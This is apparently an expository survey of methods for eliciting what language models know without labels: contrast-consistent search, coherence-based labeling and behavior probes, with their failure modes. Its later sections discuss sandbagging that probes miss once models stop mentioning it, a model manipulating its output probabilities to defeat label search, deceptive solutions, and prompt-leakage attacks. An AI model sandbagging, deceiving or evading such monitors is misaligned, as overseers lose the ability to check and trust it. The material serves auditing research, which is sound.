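The case for the method rests on the expectation that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth at all. Let h(q) be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe with p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q). Substituting these values into the consistency term gives

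[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The confidence term, min{h, 1 − h}², is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The average prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is the value of h.

For a concrete case, let h be 1 if a question begins with the word "Is":

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
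|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |

This probe answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the other two. It gets two of the three wrong even though its loss is as low as possible.

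The second theorem covers real probes, which cannot reach a loss of exactly zero because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. For any probe p and any yes-or-no feature g, there is another probe that has the same loss as p and whose verdicts match g on every question. This new probe keeps p's probabilities wherever p's verdict agrees with g. Wherever they disagree, it replaces each of p(x+) and p(x−) with one minus its value.

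For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a consistency term of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and so does the reversed pair with 0.1 and 0.8. The confidence term needs a small correction for the theorem to hold, because the original version rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues square the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.01 for both pairs.

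The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. On the training data, a linear probe is often enough. With 600 questions and one prompt wording, there are 1,200 statements, and a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labeling of them, for the reason Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave. Roger found severe overfitting, with the loss on new questions sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a probe would get by assigning a probability of 0.4 to every statement.

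The feature the probe finds therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues knew of no argument that these would favor knowledge over other features, so they tested this experimentally.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The experiments used three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared contrast-consistent search, started from 50 random initializations, with two other methods that use no labels: the principal-component variant, and k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. They also trained a supervised probe on the answer key. The probe worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still available in the activations when the other methods missed them.

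The first experiment used positive and negative film reviews. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The principal-component variant and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly from many of its starting points but not from others.

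This result is puzzling at first, because both statements in a pair end with the same added word. A probe that simply detects "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can still mislead the search. Let a be +1 if the answer in the statement is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the model also represents their product, a × w, along a direction of its own, as earlier work suggests models can do:

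| End of the statement | a | w | a × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Within each pair, w stays the same but a × w changes sign, as the loss requires. Subtracting the means removes a but not a × w, because its values for "Banana" and "Shed" cancel out in each mean.

Truth has the same form. A statement is true when a × s is +1, where s is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Both a × w and a × s satisfy the loss, so the search tends to find whichever is more salient.

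In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes. Each statement gives both Alice's opinion and the proposed answer as "positive" or "negative", so a probe that only detects whether the two words match would give the same results. The experiment shows that the methods missed the sentiment, but it cannot establish that they found a character's beliefs.

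The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other two label-free methods mostly kept giving the correct topic. This result is the least secure because the instruction-tuned model did not show the effect and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

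The fourth experiment changed only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's label-free probes were more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid popular myths. Attributing these instructions to a professor made little difference. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such details.

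The instructions probably change how salient the information is, rather than what the model works out about each question. In a similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues, on another set of tricky claims, a supervised probe for the model Mistral-7B was 81% accurate under all three wordings, so the information was equally available each time. Contrast-consistent search averaged 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor prompt.

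Farquhar and colleagues also mention a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which the method sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

### Which part of the method does the work

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often contrast-consistent search and the principal-component variant gave the same answer. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Since the variant has no consistency loss, the researchers concluded that the loss does little in contrast-consistent search. They credit Scott Emmons with an earlier version of the argument, based on how similarly the two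 methods performed in the original results.

However, the variant is not entirely blind to consistency. Let X and Y be the projections of a pair's two statements onto a direction. Both have a mean of zero after the subtraction, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

As Laurito and colleagues point out, the first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Searching for the direction of greatest variance therefore rewards much the same things as the loss. The contrast pairs make this possible, and because researchers write them, the method in that respect takes its definition of the concept from outside the model.

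Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets where the full method works well. Probes trained on the consistency term alone averaged between 60% and 70% accuracy, while those trained on the confidence term alone averaged between 81% and 100%. The confidence term was meant only to prevent the useless solution of 0.5 everywhere, but blocking that solution in other ways did not restore the lost accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term also steers the probe toward directions with high variance. Without it, the probe can settle on directions along which the activations hardly vary, where the two statements are consistent only because both projections are close to zero.

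In most of the original datasets, correctness was among the most salient differences between the two statements, so a bias toward salient features helped the probes find it. The same bias made the probes detect "Banana" instead once the researchers had made that word more salient than the truth.

Even where the method works, the direction it finds is not unique. Roger ran the search repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. Removing the first direction from UnifiedQA's activations lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%, whereas removing the difference between the average true and the average false statement lowered it to about 50%. That difference is easy to compute with labels, and each of the 20 directions presumably captures part of it. Burns replied that he had never claimed to find a single best direction,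 and that 20 directions that sort statements the same way would be equivalent for his purposes. Roger also found evidence in the method's favor, since one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each.

These disputes matter less if an auditor can tell a good probe from a bad one, but without labels the only available score is the loss, which can favor the worse probe. Fry and colleagues trained probes on UnifiedQA for yes-or-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe gave confident probabilities but was only 52.3% accurate, while the decoder probe was 97.8% accurate even though its probabilities clustered around 0.5. An auditor who relied on confidence would have chosen the encoder probe, which was barely better than guessing.

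### Attempts to repair the method

Fry and colleagues proposed a replacement loss that rewards a large distance between the two statements of a pair and penalizes a midpoint far from zero. A number λ between 0 and 1 balances these aims. With λ chosen for accuracy, the new loss averaged 75.6% over four sets of activations, compared with 71.1% for the original. But choosing λ this way required labels, which the method was meant to avoid, so the improvement came partly from them.

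Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors such as "Banana" before training. Their repair, cluster normalization, has three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two statements in each pair. Everything that changes sign within a pair, including truth, cancels out, while the added word remains.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters based on these averages. Pairs with "Banana" should end up in one cluster and pairs with "Shed" in another.
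3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" statements and the mean of the "negative" statements separately. In the "Banana" cluster, a × w is +1 for every "positive" statement, so the subtraction now removes it.

On film reviews with distracting words, cluster normalization raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of the principal-component variant from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. When the prompt contained Alice's opinion, contrast-consistent search improved from 56% to 77%, but the variant improved by only one percentage point. Cluster normalization made almost no difference to the effects of prompt wording, where there was no separate distractor to remove.

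The repair would fail if the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones. Averaging a pair removes a × s, the truth of the statements, but leaves s, the sentiment of the review, so the third step would then delete the truth along with the distractors. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information related to knowledge, and say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. An auditor without labels could not easily tell whether it holds in a new case.

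Schouten and Bloem address a different weakness, the dependence on random starting points. They argue that the two projections should cancel relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. One version of their method finds the unit vector θ that minimizes the sum of (θ · φ̃(x+)) × (θ · φ̃(x−)) over all pairs. This sum is the consistency part of the variance formula without the confidence part. The problem has an exact solution, so the result does not vary from run to run.

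Across nine datasets, the new method roughly matched contrast-consistent search wherever the latter gave stable results. The results also showed that consistency sometimes matters. When activations were read at the full stop after each statement, the principal-component variant fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while the new method reached 93% or more. The variant probably followed a feature with high overall variance that did not distinguish the two statements.

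Another advantage of the exact solution is that it returns a ranked list of directions, each scored for consistency. If one direction stands out, that suggests the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, while several suggest that they don't. Two directions stood out for COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. A typical item asks what happened after a host served dinner to his guests, and offers "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry".

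The top direction picked the right answer no more often than chance. By reading the examples with the most extreme scores, Schouten and Bloem found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time. They could tell from the ranking, without any labels, that more than one feature was present, but they still needed human readers to interpret the first direction and an answer key to recognize the second as truth.

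### Finding concepts by their logical shape

If negation is too weak a constraint, researchers can add stronger ones. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group that included Laurito, described contrast-consistent search as one case of a general strategy, which is to write down the relations a concept must satisfy and then search the model for features that satisfy them. The group calls this searching for a concept's "shape". The strategy resembles Ramsification, a technique in philosophy that defines a theory's unfamiliar terms as whatever makes the theory's statements true.

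For truth, the additional relations could come from the rules of inference. If a model treats "A" and "if A, then B" as true, the feature should also mark "B" as true. For probability, the values for "A" and "B" constrain the values for "A and B" and "A or B". The proposal extends to concepts that nobody has labels for, such as a model's preferences. A feature that represents how much a model values an outcome should give a lottery between two outcomes the weighted average of their values.

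Stronger relations would exclude many of the features that satisfy the original loss. For example, a feature that tracks whether a question begins with "Is" will not generally obey the rules for "and" and "or". But Hänni admits that other quantities can satisfy even the stronger relations. The expectation of any quantity, such as the amount of money in a lottery, is also a weighted average, so the relation does not distinguish what a model values from anything else it can estimate. The group had not yet run the experiments it proposed.

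Farquhar and colleagues see a similar difficulty for truth. Language models learn to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so representing what a particular person or group believes would be useful for them. A sensible character's beliefs follow the rules of logic about as well as the model's own knowledge does, so adding more rules would not separate the two. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described is one such character. Distinguishing it from the model's own knowledge would again require correctly labeled questions on which the simulator's answers differ from what the model knows.

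## Labels chosen by the model for their coherence

Hänni's group proposed writing down the relations a concept must satisfy. A language model has already learned from its training text which statements tend to go together, including many relations nobody could list. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses this knowledge to label a whole dataset at once. ICM searches for labels the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule. It uses only the probabilities the model gives to words such as "True" and "False" after reading a claim, not the model's activations.

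### Scoring a set of labels

Let D be a set of items x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on. For each item, the model reads all the other items with their labels and then gives a probability to the item's own label. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the mutual predictability of the set:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled items)

A second quantity, I(D), counts the pairs of labels that break a rule, for example by marking two different answers to one problem as true. The score combines the two, with a number α that sets their relative weight:

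U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The table uses made-up probabilities to compare five ways of labeling four claims: 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 13, 6 + 8 = 14 and 6 + 8 = 15. The formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, so two such pairs give I(D) = 4.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the rest | P(D) | I(D) if two answers cannot both be true | I(D) if exactly one must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
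| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | 4 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | 4 |

Both uniform labelings score higher than the correct one when only predictability counts, because a model that has seen three items with the same label will expect that label again. The rule that two different answers cannot both be true excludes labeling everything "True" but permits labeling everything "False". The stricter rule excludes both, and the correct labeling then has the highest score with α = 1. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules from a task that compares two replies to a user, the search almost always gave every item the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

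The second row reverses every correct label without breaking a rule. Contrast-consistent search needs an answer key to distinguish such a reversal from the correct labeling. ICM can distinguish them without one because its labels are ordinary words, and the model has learned from its training text that "True" is more likely to follow a correct sum than a wrong one.

Trying every possible labeling would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set step by step:

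1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. Pick another item and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current set.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, try each permitted combination of labels for the two conflicting items and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks as the search goes on.

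The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 2 when T is 10, and a 14% chance when T is 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps it escape a poor set of labels. The search can also revisit items it has already labeled, which limits the damage from a bad start. On TruthfulQA, starting with only wrong labels reduced final accuracy moderately.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty in the score is often too weak. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and at that value the all-true labeling in the table would score higher than the correct one, about −14 against −21. They found that maximizing U without the repair step left many rules broken.

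### Results without correct labels

The finished labels serve as training data. Researchers either put them in the prompt as worked examples or fine-tune the model on them. Wen and colleagues did this with pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which had no further training as assistants. The tasks were to judge solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), answers to TruthfulQA's misleading questions, and pairs of replies to user requests (Alpaca). A fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy in percent on new examples:

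| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Training on single human judgments | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

Wen and colleagues chose the gender task because language models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were correct about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, compared with roughly 80% for the model trained on ICM's labels. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could score answers that the annotators could not reliably judge.

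Label accuracy does not fully explain these results. When Wen and colleagues instead used equally accurate labels with random errors, the model did worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict how people of a given country or political party would answer survey questions. On two surveys, the predictions scored about eight percentage points lower with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. Random errors don't harm a probe trained on unlimited examples, as an earlier section showed, but a prompt holds perhaps a hundred or two. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels also fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the labels reinforce the model's version of a concept, which helps only where that version is right.

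In their most ambitious test, the researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, without human labels. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, basic ICM cannot handle long inputs because many examples must fit into the prompt. The researchers therefore used a variant that fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest. They used it to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, on those labels and used it to guide the assistant's training.

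The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. However, the reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two difficult test sets, the human-trained reward model was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were close to chance.

### When coherence misses the target

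Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and prepared pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The prompt asked which poem was better, and the correct answer was always the one with "sun". ICM did no better than guessing. The model had learned many concepts of a good poem, but nothing in the prompt connected them to the sun. An auditor looking for an unusual concept would face the same problem, since ICM finds the concept that the model associates with the wording of the task.

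An auditor can't detect such a failure from the coherence score, because a set of labels can be coherent and wrong. Mahbub and colleagues saw this with Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries for which ICM did worst. They added four correct survey answers per country, one in each of four splits of the data, and reran the search around them. For Nigeria, accuracy on new questions rose by more than thirty points, to 70%, but the coherence score fell, so an auditor who chose between the two sets of labels by coherence would have kept the less accurate one.

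The score was more useful for deciding where to ask for help. The four answers were for the questions whose labels were hardest to predict from the other labels. When the researchers picked questions at random instead, accuracy for Nigeria reached only 42%.

### What came from outside the model

ICM takes no correct labels as input, but these experiments still used information from outside the model. People wrote the task descriptions, which determine what concept the labels stand for, and the logical rules, one of which turned out to contain part of the answer key.

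Each TruthfulQA question has several answers to classify. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, report that Wen and colleagues derived the consistency rule for this dataset from the true labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if both were true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. For a question with six answers, this cuts the possible labelings from 64 to two. If the model recognizes one answer as obviously wrong, the rule determines the other five labels. The near-parity with correct labels on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that coherence alone is enough. The rules for the other tasks do not use the answer key in this way.

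Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems and checked the steps of the math solutions for correctness. A production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the two assistants. That comparison measures the assistants by another Anthropic model's standards, and such a model can share the biases of the system it grades.

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, so they reran the search on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They also did not use labeled data to choose α. But they needed correct labels to find out that the method had worked, and they say that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

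### Simpler methods and sudden collapse

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM matter. Examples make the task clear even when their labels are random, and merely showing the model such examples recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between no examples and many correctly labeled ones.

A second method, bootstrapped few-shot labeling, first asks the model about some items without examples. It puts those answers into a prompt as examples for labeling a new batch, then uses the new labels as examples for the next batch. With logical rules enforced between rounds, this recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. It also takes much less compute than ICM, which recomputes the probability of every existing label each time it evaluates a new one.

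These results held for training sets of about 2,000 items. With around 30,000, training on correct labels gained another ten points, while the methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then dropped to 46% before the search finished 256 items. They would have needed correct labels to identify the peak and stop there.

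Researchers have found a similar pattern in a related kind of training. A model answers a problem several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that methods of this type improve accuracy at first and later reduce it, because they strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the effect for a problem with two possible answers. If the model gives one of them with probability p and votes among three attempts, the average push toward that answer is

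F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that is right 60% of the time gets a push of 0.048 toward the correct answer, and one that is right 40% of the time gets an equal push away from it.

Models sometimes end up giving the same answer to every problem, which the formula does not explain. Ding attributes this to features that all problems share, such as a general leaning toward one answer. Training on N problems gives each problem's own parameters a 1/N share of the signal, but a shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. With enough problems, the shared leaning can grow before the individual answers have settled. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Like the uniform labelings in the arithmetic example, the collapsed answers are highly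 predictable and useless.

### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why coherence often leads to correct answers. They define the coherence χ of a set of answers as the sum of each answer's log₂ probability given the answers before it. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others, so the theory covers a closely related method, not ICM itself.

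In their example, a person chooses sauces for a burger and for fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and mayonnaise on only one has a probability of zero. Mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a probability of 0.35, but the probability of both together is only 0.175. Choosing the most probable sauce for each dish separately could give mustard and ketchup, even though the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both.

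Apart from rounding, the negative of coherence is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities. The two mayonnaise answers take 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximizing coherence therefore means looking for the shortest description, which is a standard way to avoid fitting noise in statistics.

The theory's first guarantee concerns answers that someone has checked against N randomly chosen correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy on all questions differs from accuracy on the checked ones by at most

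√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Suppose the answers take 100 bits and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 correct labels, the two accuracies are within 32 percentage points of each other, and with 10,000 they are within 10 points. With no correct labels, the bound is infinite, so coherence alone does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the probabilities come from the model closest to the process that generates correct answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained language model. The theorem assumes that δ is extremely small, far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for answers that take 100 bits. If δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound guarantees nothing without well over a thousand correct labels.

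Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, and that they did not compare coherence with alternatives. They also note that their theory requires the order of the examples not to matter, which is only approximately true of language models. They conjecture that coherence can work without a separate term for accuracy on labeled data, and they support this with an informal argument.

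They call the full pipeline semi-supervised because the correct answers enter earlier, through pretraining. The coherence search adds no labels, but the model has already been trained on a large amount of text in which people state facts and solve problems. They also use this point to answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent, because most such theories contradict the training text and so get low scores. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. The reply works best for fringe beliefs, since a mistake that most writers repeat would raise coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues expect failures where salient human beliefs are consistently wrong.

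One experiment by Qiu and colleagues bears directly on audits. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to score math solutions by the much stronger GPT-5, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing. When scoring solutions one at a time, the small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable each group of about five related solutions became when the model scored them together. This increase was larger for the honest groups. GPT-5 was prompted to produce the deceptive solutions, so the result may not extend to a model that has learned to deceive.

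### Three stress tests

Most of these experiments used datasets with three convenient properties: truth was among the most salient features, true and false items were about equally common, and every item had a definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each property in turn. They tested bootstrapped few-shot labeling, contrast-consistent search and its principal-component variant, among other methods, on Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs less computation and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

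The first task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered performance by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered performance the most because it was the most salient to the model. Cluster normalization, which Laurito and colleagues designed to counter such distractors, did not appreciably improve the results.

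Those distractors were artificial, but LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, contains a natural one. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, but nearly all of them still followed it more closely than correctness when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

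Auditors often look for something rare, such as one malicious program among many harmless ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of distractors such as length.

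On the math problems, contrast-consistent search got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the earlier argument about subtracting the means predicts. But it did at least as well as with balanced data when all the solutions were incorrect. The argument predicts a failure in that case too, so it cannot fully explain the results.

**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between. The researchers measured how much of the overall spread in scores came from the math:

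relative confidence = ½Var(math) / Var(all scores)

The measure gives math and opinion items equal total weight. It is 0.5 if both have the same distribution of scores, and rises to 0.9 if they have the same average but the variance for opinions is only a ninth as large. Every method without labels for these items stayed below 0.6, even though some separated correct from incorrect math with an AUROC above 0.8. Some had learned to tell math from politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) states in its summary that bootstrapping came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct.

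These tests also gave the unsupervised probes an advantage, because the researchers used correct labels to decide which side meant "true", as in the original work on contrast-consistent search.

### Help from easier tasks

An auditor who cannot label the hard cases may still have correct labels for easy ones. Training on the easy cases and hoping that the result carries over to the hard ones is called easy-to-hard generalization. Christiano and colleagues examined the same approach with their reporter, and it has the same weakness here.

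Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. On the malicious commands, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, well above any method trained on mostly safe sequences. The probe's training data did not include those sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached only 0.67.

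Other results are also mixed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual recall, but a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred only weakly. Truth directions did not carry over to harder tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a similar disagreement about training whole models. Some studies found easy examples almost as useful as hard ones, while another found they helped very little.

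*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the suggestion that training on checkable tasks will improve a model's performance on vaguer ones, as seems to have happened with writing. But models may have improved at writing because people can judge it fairly reliably and so gave them good feedback. That would not help with research questions where the feedback is unreliable.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining approaches. One trained a single probe on the loss of contrast-consistent search for the hard task and on correct labels for the easy one. Others took a weighted vote among up to 256 probes, assuming that at least some would track the truth. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest of the group or by its accuracy on the easy task. Voting among principal components solved the LIAR problem and was the only approach there to track factual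 correctness more closely than political leaning. It failed on the online comments, and no combination worked reliably across all three challenges.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues could report these failures because they had answer keys. Such methods are developed for situations without a key, where the output looks the same whether the labels track truth or political leaning. On LIAR, an auditor without a key would see confident labels and a prompt that is clearly about facts. Good results on standard benchmarks would add false reassurance, since those benchmarks lack the features that cause these failures.

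The researchers give the example of a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector does not work, people might not find out until it fails catastrophically. The researchers recommend testing methods on datasets with the difficulties expected in real use, but warn that a method that passes could still fail because of a difficulty nobody anticipated. Their own tests did not include a model that deliberately interferes with the search for labels. Such a model could interfere by manipulating its output probabilities, which are all that ICM and bootstrapping use.

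## Probes labeled by what the model does or says

Methods that search for a concept without labeled examples often find a different concept from the one the auditor had in mind. An auditor who wants to detect a particular behavior can instead label examples of it and train a probe, usually in four steps:

1. Collect some transcripts in which the model shows the behavior and others in which it does not.
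2. Label each transcript with a rule that checks what the model did, or with a judge model that reads its answer or its written reasoning.
3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations.
4. Score the probe on transcripts left out of the training.

*I’ve Decided to Leak* (2025) applies this recipe to prompt leakage, in which a user gets a model to reveal the confidential instructions it received from its operator. Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every model in the study, even with new instructions and new attacks. The probes used activations from before the model wrote its first word, so they could not have detected the leak in the model's text. They could still have detected the wording of the attack, but their success on new attacks makes it less likely that they relied on particular phrases.

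Other probes use activations from the reasoning or the answer, which is also where a judge finds the evidence for its label.

### Detecting the words behind the label

Suppose experimenters know which transcripts show sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In 80% of those transcripts the model's reasoning includes a remark such as "I should get this one wrong", and no honest transcript does. A probe that detects only the remark ranks these transcripts above every honest one and ranks the remaining 20% at random. If v is the share with a remark, the probe's AUROC is

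v + ½(1 − v) = (1 + v)/2

With v = 0.8, this is 0.90, which looks like a good detector. But anyone reading the reasoning could have found the same cases, and the probe is useless for the other 20%. Testing the probe on new transcripts will not reveal this failure if they contain such remarks equally often.

The problem is worse if a judge assigns the labels by reading the model's reasoning. The judge will label sandbagging "honest" if the reasoning doesn't mention it, and a probe that detects the sandbagging will then lose points, as a probe does when it detects a belief that the model misreports.

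*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much this matters for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behavior, such as system prompts or written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers already apply this filter when they test monitors that read a model's output, so comparing such a monitor with a probe given unfiltered text unfairly favors the probe.

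The researchers also trained models to show the behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests to 0.51, and that of bias probes fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training changes a model in other ways too, so the missing text may not explain the whole drop. Still, the sandbagging probes did no better than guessing when models didn't mention sandbagging, which is when an auditor would need them.

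Single words can mislead a probe. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes for malicious intent in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. After the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended on vocabulary. But as with Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit, a score this far below 0.5 means the ranking was reversed, so it isn't evidence that the information is missing.

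A fairer test uses pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had further weaknesses on such pairs, and training on similar pairs helped considerably in a small pilot study.

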